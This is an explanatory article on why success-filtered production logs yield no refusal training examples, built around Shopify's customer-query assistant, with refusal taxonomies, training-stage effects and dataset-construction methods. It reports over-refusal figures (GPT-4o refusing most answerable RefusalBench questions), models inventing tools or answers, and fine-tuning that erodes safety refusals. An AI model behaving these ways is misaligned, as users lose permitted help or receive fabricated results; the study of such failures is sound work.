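# Why production logs cannot supply training data for refusals, and how synthetic refusal datasets are built

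## What a refusal is and how a model learns to give one

Broadly, a refusal is any response that declines to carry out a request as asked, whatever the reason. A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies turn a general model into a product by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on examples of a particular job. Production logs, which record real users' requests and the deployed system's responses, are a convenient source of these examples, and engineers normally keep only the interactions that went well. A model fine-tuned on thousands of good answers and almost no refusals will answer requests that it should turn down. Because the logs contain so few refusals, developers have to create them.

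Shopify, whose software runs online shops, has described a case that shows the problem well. Its assistant for merchants, Sidekick, has a planner that interprets what the merchant wants and passes each part of the job to a specialised "skill" model. One of these skills turns plain English into a query in Shopify's own query language, and the query returns a list of customers. Suppose a merchant asks for "customers who are doctors". Shopify stores no occupations, so no query can produce the list and the right response is to say so. (The fine-tuned model wrote a query that matched nobody.)

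### Refusals and their neighbours

Telling the merchant that the shop stores no occupation data is a capability refusal, because the system lacks the data, tool or function that the request needs. The request is acceptable, but even a more capable model could not fulfil it. If Shopify added an occupation field, the same refusal would be wrong.

Now suppose the merchant wants a list of everyone who has bought a pregnancy test, to advertise prams to them, but the shop's rules forbid targeting people by their health. The order history shows who these customers are, and the query is easy to write. Declining is a policy refusal, because the system could comply but a rule forbids it.

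Abstention is a refusal due to the model's own limits, when it does not know the answer or is unlikely to get it right. A merchant might ask for customers whose second order came within thirty days of their first, leaving out orders with a partial refund. The data exist and no rule forbids the query, but the model may get such queries wrong more often than right. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses "abstention" for every refusal to answer, including refusals of harmful requests. The narrower sense is useful because a better model should abstain less, but it would still have to refuse a query that needs an occupation field the data lack.

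Clarifying questions and handoffs look like refusals but are not. If the merchant asks for "my best customers", the assistant can ask whether "best" means the most money spent or the most orders. If the merchant asks the customer-list skill for last month's sales, the skill should hand the request to the analytics skill. The customer-list skill writes no query, but the merchant still gets an answer.

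Shopify's labels only partly follow these distinctions. They cover a missing capability, a request for the wrong skill, an ambiguous request, and a request that becomes solvable once the planner has fetched more information. Policy refusals and abstentions have no label. That may be reasonable for a tool that only writes customer queries, but a developer who copied the scheme for a medical or legal assistant would need to add both.

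### "Cannot" and "should not"

The names "cannot" and "should not" for the two main branches come from *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), in which von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues set out to classify the refusals already present in public training data. They found that earlier taxonomies and evaluation datasets often dealt only with "should not". One of the catalogues of harm they reviewed has 939 instructions that a responsible model should decline, and another sorts requests into 45 categories. There was less work on requests that a model is unable to fulfil, and most of it concerned unanswerable questions.

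The idea is a little older than the names. Wen and colleagues had already sorted reasons to abstain by whether they concern the query, the model's knowledge or human values. CoCoNot, a dataset that Brahman and colleagues released in 2024, covered incomplete and unsupported requests as well as unsafe ones. Von Recum and colleagues added a single taxonomy for both branches, with human labels on real refusals.

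They count 16 categories. Their list of definitions includes one for responses that are not refusals and one for an exception (translating or reformatting text that the user supplies), which leaves 14 reasons to refuse:

- **Should not:** a developer's instruction forbids it (the "chain of command"), illegality, hazardous information, intellectual property, privacy, and explicit or offensive content.
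- **Cannot:** a missing modality such as drawing, insufficient skill, events after the training data end, facts that nobody knows, facts absent from the training data, missing context, questions about the model's personal tastes, and a false premise.

The request for doctors fits awkwardly because the taxonomy covers what general chatbots decline, and they have no customer database that could lack a column. The nearest category is the one for modalities, which includes software interfaces the model cannot call. The taxonomy also classes a request for missing context as a refusal, such as asking where the user is before recommending a restaurant. Shopify would treat that as asking for clarification, so anyone who uses the labelled data for a product has to re-sort at least that category.

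For the human-labelled data, the researchers started from a few known refusals, searched public datasets for similar text and used a language model to check the candidates. Eight annotators then split the 8,650 request-response pairs among them, reviewing and correcting labels proposed by GPT-4o. More than half of the pairs (4,894) come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large log of chatbot conversations, so raw logs do contain refusals, at least when they haven't been filtered for success. Because the researchers searched specifically for refusals, the collection can't be used to estimate how common they are.

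Annotators agreed only moderately on the reasons for refusal. Four people independently labelled 501 of the pairs without seeing GPT-4o's suggestions. Each annotator's agreement with the majority was between 0.50 and 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and all four chose the same category in 27% of cases. Some of the disagreement arose because the researchers had deliberately picked unusual examples to stress the taxonomy. Many of the logged refusals also gave no reason, so the annotators had to guess it from the request.

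The categories also overlap, and von Recum and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable. For example, a text-only model that declines to draw an obscene picture has two sufficient reasons, since it cannot draw and the picture is obscene. Shopify requires its labels to be mutually exclusive because it found that overlapping labels produce inconsistent training data. Both positions can be right, because a description of everything chatbots decline can allow two labels on one example, while a training set for one skill needs a single correct response to each request. In practice, such a training set needs a rule for which reason takes precedence. If a merchant asks for a list of pregnant customers, and the shop neither stores that information nor permits its use, someone has to decide which reason the assistant gives.

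*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a later taxonomy, which sorts refusals by whether they cite a lack of capacity, the system's policy, the ethics of the request, or no reason. Two coders agreed perfectly on these labels over 100 responses, which suggests that much of the earlier disagreement came from guessing at unstated reasons. But four labels are also much easier to apply than 16, and all the prompts were harmful. A drawback for building training data is that the scheme counts a response as a capacity refusal even when the model claims to be unable to do something it is only forbidden to do.

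### How training produces refusals

Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of a request and the desired response. Training adjusts the model so that each correct next token in the response becomes more probable. For a request *x* and a response *y*₁ … *y*ₜ, it reduces the sum of −log *p*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yᵢ*₋₁) over all the tokens. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this a per-token update. A pair in which the response explains that the shop stores no occupations makes that explanation more likely for this request, and may make similar explanations more likely for "customers who own a dog". No pair marks any response as wrong. If the dataset contains no refusals, this stage does not push the model towards refusing. Refusals can be a small share of the dataset, though. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the mix for Olmo 3, a model with openly published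 training data, in which 10,957 of 2.1 million fine-tuning examples, about half a percent, come from CoCoNot.

Preference training supplies the missing negative examples. Each item holds one request with two responses, one chosen and one rejected, and training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the other. The most frequently mentioned method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs directly instead of first training a separate model to score responses (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). In the doctors example, the chosen response would be the refusal and the rejected response would be the query that matches nobody. A needless refusal can also be the rejected response in a pair. What the model learns therefore depends on who chooses the responses. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the developers of the earlier Olmo 2 built its 378,341 pairs by sampling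 responses from 20 language models and having GPT-4o grade them against a rubric. The best response became the chosen one, and a random one of the rest became the rejected one. Under such a scheme, a refusal is chosen only if it scores higher than the most plausible attempt to comply.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a scoring procedure assigns each a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check, which *OLMo-Detect* describes as a fixed, rule-based verifier. In the recipe of *Tulu 3* (2024), a response, such as an answer to a mathematics problem, receives a reward only when the verifier finds it correct. A refusal then receives the same reward as a wrong guess, and because guesses are sometimes right, this training favours guessing unless the developer changes the reward.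 Wen and colleagues cite work that does so by ranking abstention above an incorrect answer.

Developers usually run these stages one after another, and a later stage can undo part of an earlier one. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on harmful requests. On SORRY-Bench, a standard set of such requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 3.0% in the non-reasoning branch. DPO raised it again, and after reinforcement learning it was 3.9%. On a second benchmark, the same branch's rate rose from 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 9.8% at the end. A language model judged one response per prompt, so the small rise on SORRY-Bench is weak evidence, but the doubling on the second benchmark is stronger. These figures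 cover only harmful requests, but a developer who adds capability refusals at the first stage has reason to test for them again after the last.

It is less clear whether learning one kind of refusal helps with another. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts: a question about something fictional or unsupported, a question that breaks a safety rule, and a nearly identical answerable version of each. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models. Classifiers trained to separate the unsafe prompts from their harmless versions also separated the unknowable questions from their answerable versions with 80 to 86% accuracy. Classifiers trained on the unknowable questions separated unsafe prompts from harmless ones with 58 to 63% accuracy. The two kinds of refusal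 evidently share some internal mechanisms, so a model's existing safety training may help it learn other refusals. However, the researchers kept only prompts that all six models already handled as intended, and a question about a fictional person differs from one about a missing database field.

### Refusal recall and the false-refusal rate

A test of refusals needs both requests that the model should refuse and requests that it should carry out. Each response then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the model should have refused and whether it did.

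| | Model refuses | Model does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Request to refuse** | correct refusal (*A*) | missed refusal (*B*) |
| **Request to carry out** | false refusal (*C*) | attempted answer (*D*) |

Refusal recall is *A* / (*A* + *B*), the share of requests the model should refuse that it does refuse. The false-refusal rate is *C* / (*C* + *D*), the share of requests it should carry out that it refuses. Suppose a test of the shop assistant has 100 requests it should refuse and 900 it should carry out. If it refuses 80 of the 100 and 45 of the 900, its refusal recall is 80% and its false-refusal rate is 5%. Cell *D* includes wrong answers as well as right ones, so neither number measures how good the customer lists are. Requests that call for a clarifying question or a hand-over belong in neither row and need a separate count.

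Published figures do not always follow these definitions. Wen and colleagues give a formula for "abstention recall" whose denominator also includes wrong answers to answerable questions because, in their view, the model should have abstained there too. If 90 of the shop assistant's attempted answers were wrong, its recall by that formula would be 80 / (80 + 20 + 90), or 42%, instead of 80%, even though it refused the same questions. The formula makes sense for abstention, where a likely error is a reason to decline. For capability refusals, it combines two different faults, failing to refuse a request the model cannot fulfil and giving a wrong answer to one it can.

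Either rate is easy to perfect by making the other worse. A model that refuses everything, for example, has a recall of 100%. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) planted defects such as contradictions and missing facts in passages that a model had to answer from. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have given, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. Those answerable questions also had small planted flaws, which a competent model should be able to work around, so ordinary users would probably get fewer false refusals.

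GPT-4o was also poor at identifying the kind of defect, with an accuracy of 54.1%. Neither rate measures this error, which would matter in a shop. If the model tells a merchant that a rule forbids the list of doctors, the merchant will ask for permission when the actual problem is missing data.

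## Why a log of successful interactions contains no refusals

When a merchant types a request, the deployed model responds and the system stores both in the production log. Engineers later run a success filter over the log and train on the request-response pairs that pass. The filter might test whether a query runs, use an LLM judge (a language model that grades examples), or look for signs that the user was satisfied. A request that the model should have refused can fail to become a refusal example at any of these steps.

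### Three ways to lose a refusal

The deployed model may never have refused. If it responds to the request "customers who are doctors" with a query, the log contains that query, and filtering cannot replace it with an explanation that Shopify does not store customers' occupations.

Models often answer when they shouldn't. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on a collection of datasets that include unanswerable questions, and even the best models of the time struggled to abstain on most of the datasets. Models that got more answers right were better at abstaining on maths problems with missing information, but worse at abstaining on questions about events after their training data ended.

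Capability refusals have a similar problem. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) had ChatGPT-4o write requests that each needed one of 296 software tools, and then withheld the tool. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was tested with its reasoning mode off. With no tools available, it made one up in 4.1% of cases. When it was given an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a weather question, it misused that tool or made up a better one in 36.2% of cases. Shopify's customer-list skill resembles the second test, because the model always has a query language available and can write something in it.

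If the model writes a bad query and the filter catches it, the filter discards the whole interaction, including the merchant's request. This keeps the bad query out of the training set, but it may also remove the only example of a merchant asking for customers who are doctors. A filter that accepts only valid customer queries would also discard a correct refusal, such as a sentence explaining that the shop has no occupation data.

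A bad answer that passes the filter does more damage, because training then makes that answer more likely. The query for doctors is hard to catch because it can be valid, run without errors and return an empty list. An empty list is also the right result for many ordinary requests, such as a request for customers in Iceland who spent over $10,000 last week. To catch the mistake, the filter would need a list of which facts about customers the shop stores.

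Shopify fine-tuned an open-source model for this skill on tens of thousands of production queries, with identifying details removed. Every query had passed evaluation, and none was a refusal. The empty list for doctors implied that a merchant had no such customers, but Shopify had no way of knowing. The company reports badly targeted marketing and confused users, and says the problem did not show up in its training metrics.

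Shopify doesn't describe the evaluation, but it probably passed some bad answers. Outside annotators labelled certain requests as impossible, and Shopify found the same requests among its production successes. The annotators may have been wrong about a few of these, but a simple check would miss an error such as a query for missing data that returns an empty list.

### A worked example

Suppose that an assistant that never refuses receives 10,000 requests, 600 of which are impossible to fulfill. It answers 90% of the other 9,400 correctly and all 600 impossible ones incorrectly. The filter keeps every correct answer and mistakenly keeps 20% of the wrong ones.

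| | Requests | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Possible** | 9,400 | 8,460 | 940 | 8,648 | 752 |
| **Impossible** | 600 | 0 | 600 | 120 | 480 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 8,460 | 1,540 | 8,768 | 1,232 |

The resulting training set of 8,768 pairs contains no refusals, and 120 of its pairs teach the model to answer requests it should turn down. The set could still look sound in a spot check because about 96.5% of its answers are right. An engineer who read 100 pairs at random would expect to find three or four bad ones, of which only one or two would involve an impossible request.

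Making the filter stricter or looser wouldn't fix this. A filter that caught every wrong answer would remove the 120 bad pairs, which contain the last of the impossible requests, and the remaining 8,460 pairs would contain no examples of when to refuse. A filter that kept half of the wrong answers would leave 300 impossible requests in the set, all with bad answers.

### Why more data and reweighting do not help

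For any given request, let *r* be the probability that the deployed model refuses it. Let *a* be the probability that the filter keeps a refusal, and *b* the probability that it keeps an attempted answer. Among the retained pairs for that request, the share of refusals is

*ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*).

If *r* is zero, the share is zero whatever the filter does. The share is also zero if *a* is zero, as it is when the filter accepts only valid queries. If the model never refuses anything, *r* is zero for every request, so the training set contains no refusals.

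Collecting more logs doesn't solve the problem. A log ten times as long as the one in the example would contain 1,200 impossible requests with bad answers and still no refusals.

Reweighting, the usual remedy for cases that are too rare in a sample, cannot help here because the log contains no refusals to count more than once. Reweighting the requests instead would make the problem worse. The filter keeps one in five impossible requests, so each survivor would count five times, and the 120 bad pairs would have the weight of 600. The mix of requests would then match real traffic, but the model would learn the wrong response to the impossible ones more thoroughly.

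A language model gives almost any response some small probability, so *r* is usually tiny rather than zero. The difference rarely matters in practice. If the model refused one impossible request in 10,000, and 6% of requests were impossible, the log would need about 167,000 requests to contain one refusal on average.

A good filter helps once refusals are reasonably common. Suppose the model refuses 10% of impossible requests, and the filter keeps every correct refusal and 20% of the bad answers. From the 600 impossible requests, the filter then keeps 60 refusals and 108 bad answers, so refusals make up 36% of the retained examples, up from 10% before filtering. Most of the retained examples are still bad answers, and training on them would reinforce the wrong behaviour. With this filter, refusals outnumber bad answers only if the model refuses more than one in six impossible requests.

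### The same problem in lending and bail

This problem closely resembles one that statisticians call selective labels, in which the right answer is visible only for cases that an earlier decision let through. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) gives lending and bail as examples. A bank has to grant a loan to find out whether the applicant repays it, and a judge has to release a defendant for the court to find out whether they stay out of trouble on bail.

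A model trained on the bank's records therefore learns how likely approved applicants are to repay, which may differ a lot from the likelihood for all applicants. Chen and colleagues show that collecting more records does not remove this error, because the measured error rate converges to the true rate for approved applicants, which can differ from the rate for all applicants.

Standard corrections work only if every kind of applicant had some chance of approval, a condition statisticians call positivity or overlap. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that this condition often fails when experts make the decisions, because they reject the clearest cases every time. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges never release them, the records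 can't show what would have happened if they had. The assistant's log fails the condition in the same way, because a refusal has zero probability of appearing in it.

Chen and colleagues partly solve this problem by using differences in leniency between judges. A lenient judge might release a defendant whom a strict judge would detain, so if courts assign judges at random, the lenient judges' records provide some evidence of how the strict judges' detainees would have behaved if released. A company could similarly send requests at random to several models, provided that at least one of them sometimes refused. If none did, the company would still have no refusals to study, just as a court where no judge ever releases a murder suspect has no data on how such suspects behave after release.

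Testing can miss the gap too. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked with 83,311 referrals to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. They altered the records to simulate workers who correctly and confidently dismissed many calls. A model trained only on investigated calls made serious errors, which showed up only when the test also included dismissed calls. On the real records the difference was slight, because workers reliably dismissed few calls.

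An assistant's test set has the same weakness if it comes from the filtered log. In the worked example, a developer who held back some of the 8,768 pairs for testing would find no refusals among them. The model would even earn credit for reproducing the bad answers to impossible requests. This could explain why Shopify's training metrics looked fine, although the company doesn't say how it built its tests.

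De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling the gap with experts' decisions. Where experts almost always reject a type of case, the method treats rejection as the right answer and adds those cases to the training data. This relies on a record of expert rejections. An assistant that answers everything leaves no such record, so someone has to supply the missing decisions afterwards.

Missing labels are much easier to recover for refusals than for loans. A lender can't find out later whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, but anyone who knows what data Shopify stores can correctly label the request "customers who are doctors" a year later. Shopify's eventual remedy relied on people labeling a small set of requests this way.

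The problem can be much worse in medicine. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients who had suffered a cardiac arrest. Nobody can know whether 1,429 of them would have recovered, because doctors had withdrawn or limited treatment or another fatal complication had intervened. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery, but the researchers treat the estimates as informed opinions because there is no outcome to check them against. An impossible database query involves no such uncertainty. Abstentions are harder to label than capability refusals because whether a model is likely to get a question wrong depends on the model, so an annotator would need to see its answers as well as the question.

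In one respect, though, production logs are worse than loan records. Chen and colleagues' analysis assumes that any recorded outcome is the true one, which is reasonable for loan repayment. But a success filter makes mistakes, so the training set in the example has wrong labels for 120 impossible requests and no labels for another 480.

### What the raw logs still contain

A filtered log from a model that never refuses cannot contain the failures that a developer wants to train away. Shopify says that production data "by construction" cannot contain them, which is too strong as a claim about production data in general.

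The raw log in the worked example contains all 600 impossible requests, in the users' own words. They make up 6% of all requests but 39% of the interactions discarded as failures (480 of 1,232), so an engineer looking for them would do better to start with the failures. That works only if the company keeps them, and a pipeline that stores only approved pairs loses most of the impossible requests.

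The raw log contains neither the right response nor any sign that a refusal was needed. Von Recum and colleagues, whose taxonomy covers refusals in public training data, define two functions. One takes a request and its response and returns whether the response is a refusal. The other takes only the request and predicts whether the model should refuse. An engineer can work out the first by reading the log, but the second requires a judgement about what the system can and may do. Their study leaves out the second function because people disagree about that judgement for ethical and legal reasons, though there is much less to disagree about when the problem is a missing database field.

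Shopify's claim is weaker still for systems that already refuse. Their raw logs contain both the requests and correct refusals, and the filter determines whether those refusals reach the training set. A filter that selects for satisfied users may remove many of them, since few people are pleased to be refused, even correctly.

Policy refusals are another partial exception. The wording of a request often shows that it breaks a rule, so a developer can find such requests without knowing anything about the system's data or tools. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) labels 10,166 real messages to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an early open chatbot. It marks 7.1% of them as toxic and also marks 1.75% as jailbreaks, meaning attempts to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content.

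These percentages are weak evidence about a shop's assistant today, because the messages date from two weeks in spring 2023 and came from anonymous people trying out a free chatbot. A toxic message is also not always a reason to refuse, since a user might paste in an abusive message and ask how to reply to it. The study does show that people can label such requests after the fact. In a trial of 720 messages, the four researchers who labelled them agreed 96% of the time.

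Automatic tools were much less reliable. At their recommended settings, OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7% of the toxic messages in the test data, and Perspective, a widely used alternative, caught 2.7%. A success filter built on either tool would have let most of the toxic requests through, regardless of the chatbot's reply. Lin and colleagues trained their own classifier on half of the labelled messages, and it caught 68.7%.

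They also tested whether the chatbot's replies helped to identify toxic messages, reasoning that an apology would suggest the message before it was toxic. A classifier that saw only the replies did worse than one that saw only the users' messages, and adding the replies to the users' messages gave no significant improvement.

### What training on answers alone does to existing refusals

A general chat model already declines many requests before a company fine-tunes it. Recent experiments show that fine-tuning on a training set without refusals often weakens this behaviour.

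Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two open chat models on ordinary instructions and helpful responses, with no harmful requests and no refusals. They gave the models a standard set of harmful requests and had GPT-4o mini judge the responses. After training on just 100 examples, the share of unsafe responses rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent this. Versions that had started with no unsafe responses gave unsafe responses 59.6% to 85.7% of the time after fine-tuning.

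These figures come from training that updated every weight in the model and damaged its other abilities as well as its refusals. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. A developer would probably notice a drop that large and choose gentler training settings.

The results for LoRA, which needs less computation because it trains only a small set of added weights, are therefore more informative. Training on 100 examples with LoRA left Llama's refusals intact. With 5,000 examples, the share of Llama's responses that were unsafe rose to 44.8%, but its MMLU score was still 65.3%, so a developer who checked only general ability could easily miss the change. After the same training, only 9.1% of Qwen's responses were unsafe, so the damage depends heavily on the model. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety in two models trained with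 LoRA on school maths problems, though the loss was smaller than after training on harmful material.

Choosing the ordinary examples more carefully helps only a little. One explanation for the damage is that a few unusual examples push the model's weights against its safety training. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to select the 100 examples that conflicted least with that training, and more than half of the responses to harmful requests were still unsafe. Cleaning a production log more thoroughly is therefore unlikely to protect a model's refusals if the log still contains no examples of refusal.

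Abstention suffers in a similar way. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary factual questions and found that it became much more likely to make up answers to questions it couldn't answer. They then trained simple classifiers on the original model's internal activations to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and the classifiers still worked well on the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model apparently still had information about which questions it couldn't answer but no longer used it to abstain.

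The evidence on capability refusals is less direct, because Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason before using tools. Its reward on the training task doubled, and its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. But when no tool was available, the share of responses with an invented tool rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. The same training without the reasoning step raised it only to 41.4%, so most of the increase seems to come from learning to reason before acting. Training on maths problems without tools also made the model invent tools more often. Rewards that favour guessing may partly explain these increases.

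Lost refusals can be easy to restore. Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring unsafe responses back to zero after training on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Starting the response with an apology reduced unsafe responses from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama, with no further training. Shi and colleagues saw abstention recover sharply after 60 training steps on questions paired with admissions of ignorance. The models in both studies had evidently kept most of what they needed to refuse.

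A few examples may not be enough to teach a shop's assistant when to refuse. They could restore Llama's refusals of harmful requests because it had learned to recognise such requests long before anyone fine-tuned it. But it is unlikely to have learned which facts Shopify stores about customers, or that it can look up customers in Toronto but not customers who are doctors. Ten examples might restore a model's general ability to refuse, but they can't cover everything merchants might ask for that Shopify doesn't store.

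## Writing refusal examples by hand and expanding them with a language model

The most direct way to get the missing refusals is to have people write or label them. This is slow, so developers often prepare a small set by hand and use a language model to produce or label many more. Shopify, for instance, started from about 1,200 labelled requests, half of them refusals. Mistakes in the small set spread to the large one, so the manual work is worth doing carefully.

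### Writing and labelling by hand

The work starts with a list of reasons for refusing, because different reasons call for different responses. For *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts identified why 573 questions about privacy policies had no answer. Of the questions that were relevant to a privacy policy, 32% were vague or ambiguous. Of those that were also clear, 95.7% asked for something a reader could reasonably expect a policy to cover but that the policy left out. An assistant should ask what a vague question means and admit when it can't answer a clear one, but if both kinds were labeled "unanswerable", it would learn to treat them the same way.

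The list then needs guidelines specific enough that two annotators working independently would make the same decision. "Refuse if the shop lacks the data" isn't enough, because annotators also have to know which data the shop stores and how to handle borderline cases. For example, a merchant might ask for customers who are parents when the shop doesn't record parenthood but does have a history of who bought nappies. The guidelines have to specify whether the assistant should list the nappy buyers, ask the merchant whether that list would be acceptable, or refuse.

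People can then either label requests that users have already made or write new ones. Labelled requests are real, but a product with no users yet has no requests to label, so someone has to write some. Writing requests also helps cover reasons for refusing that rarely come up, but writers can only include what they think of.

The labelling tool affects the labels. Von Recum and colleagues let annotators give several reasons for a refusal, but measured progress by the number of finished items, so annotators had no incentive to add a second reason. The labels GPT-4o proposed also gave only one reason each. The researchers suspect that both features of the set-up contributed to 72.4% of the items having a single label. They also asked annotators how confident they were in each label, but discarded the scores because hardly anyone changed the default of 100.

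When annotators disagree, a developer can take the majority view, ask a more experienced person to decide, or drop the example. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) took the last and strictest approach. Its dataset began with 2,858 apparently unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora, and kept only the 1,032 that all three analysts judged unanswerable. This produces clean labels but discards 64% of the questions, probably including most of the hard ones. For a product, disagreements also help show what the guidelines lack. If annotators keep splitting over requests like the one for parents, adding a rule will help more than taking another vote.

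Finally, someone writes the response. The writer should state what the shop lacks and might suggest a list that the shop can produce. A model trained on refusals that give no reason, like many of those von Recum and colleagues collected, may learn to decline without telling the user what is missing.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Before relying on the labels, a developer can have two people label the same requests independently and compare the results. The raw percentage of agreement is too generous, because two people who labelled at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

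κ = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*),

where *Pₒ* is the observed agreement and *Pₑ* is the agreement to expect by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Suppose two annotators each decide whether an assistant should refuse or accept 100 requests.

| | B refuses | B accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| **A accepts** | 7 | 45 | 52 |
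| **Total** | 47 | 53 | 100 |

They agree on 85 requests, so *Pₒ* is 0.85. Annotator A refuses 48% of the time and B refuses 47%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would refuse 0.48 × 0.47 = 22.6% of requests and both would accept 0.52 × 0.53 = 27.6%, which makes *Pₑ* about 0.501. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501), or about 0.70.

The same 85% agreement can give a much lower kappa when refusals are rare. If both annotators refuse 2 requests, both accept 83, and they split 8 and 7 on the rest as before, chance agreement rises to 0.828 and kappa falls to 0.13. They agree on the easy requests, which are nearly all of them, but rarely on which ones to refuse. A sample drawn directly from a log will often look like this, so a developer should check kappa as well as the percentage, and make sure the sample has enough requests that at least one person would refuse.

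No fixed value separates good labels from bad ones. Von Recum and colleagues regard about 0.67 as sufficient on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that handles more than two annotators. Both measures only compare annotators with each other, so two people working from the same outdated list of database fields could agree perfectly and be wrong every time.

### Unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0

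The best-known early attempt to write such examples at scale came from reading comprehension, where a model gets a passage and a question and copies the answer out of the passage. Every question in the original Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) had an answer, so a model could do well by picking the phrase that looked most like an answer, without checking that it was one. Like a log of successful interactions, the dataset contained no questions that the model should decline to answer.

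In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) added 53,775 questions that the passages do not answer, so the right response is to say that the passage gives no answer. They wanted each question to be relevant to its passage and the passage to contain a plausible wrong answer. Otherwise a model could identify the unanswerable questions from words that were missing from the passage, or because a question asked for a company and the passage mentioned none. For example, one passage mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, and then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A crowdworker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, which makes the 1940 act a plausible wrong answer.

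Each crowdworker saw a whole article and wrote up to five unanswerable questions per paragraph. The researchers asked them to mention people or things from the paragraph and to make sure it contained a plausible answer. They also showed workers the original answerable questions to encourage a similar style. They paid $10.50 an hour and suggested spending seven minutes per paragraph, so each question cost about 25 cents if a worker wrote all five in that time. The researchers dropped questions from anyone who had written 25 or fewer on an article, to remove the work of people who had misunderstood the task and given up.

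The researchers then read 100 of the new questions to see what made them unanswerable. In 21 cases, the writer had swapped a name, number or date, and in 20 the writer had used an antonym. Another 24 asked for information the passage didn't give. Seven were actually answerable. If that rate holds for the 43,498 questions labeled unanswerable in the training set, about 3,000 of them train a model to decline when it should answer, although a sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate.

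The main score, F1, measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one. On an unanswerable question, declining earns full marks and any other response earns none. The best model of the time scored 66.3, against 89.5 for people, and a program that declined every question would have scored 48.9. The same type of model scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD. When models or people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they gave exactly the crowdworker's plausible answer about half the time.

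Rajpurkar and colleagues also compared the hand-written questions with two automatic substitutes. One paired questions with a different paragraph from the same article, and the other used rules to swap names, numbers and antonyms. The best model scored 83.0 on the mismatched paragraphs and 89.6 on the swaps, but only 67.6 on the hand-written questions. This matters for refusal datasets because a model can learn to reject obviously wrong requests without learning to judge borderline ones.

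Later models outscored people on SQuAD 2.0. But according to *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023), models still had difficulty with unanswerable questions from people who were actually seeking information. A model could evidently score well on the dataset and still miss other kinds of unanswerable question.

*Do We Know What We Don't Know?* (Sulem, Hay and Roth, 2021) tested this with very simple questions, such as "When was the arrest?" about a sentence saying only that a man was arrested for his crimes. A model trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 80.96 on that dataset's own development questions but only 28.46 on these, and 20.8 when the sentence contained a time or place that could pass for the answer. Training the model first on pairs of sentences, labelled by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, raised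 the two lower scores to 75.61 and 46.40. The model was BERT, which is weak by today's standards, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current systems. But any hand-written set of refusals could teach a model its writers' habits instead of the general rule.

Real questions can also be unanswerable in ways that a crowdworker asked to write subtle trick questions wouldn't think to imitate. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 unanswerable questions in six languages. Some were unanswerable only because the system had retrieved the wrong article, while others were too poorly defined or rested on a false premise. In a sample of 100 unanswerable search queries, *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* found that 20% weren't questions. One was the title of a Mariah Carey song followed by the word "tour".

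Automatic methods have also improved since 2018. *AGent* (2023) reports that its automatically created questions train models about as well as the hand-written ones in SQuAD 2.0. Models trained on the automatic questions did better on unanswerable questions from two other datasets, but worse on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions and on answerable questions from one of the other two datasets. Hand-written questions therefore did better in earlier comparisons partly because the automatic methods were crude.

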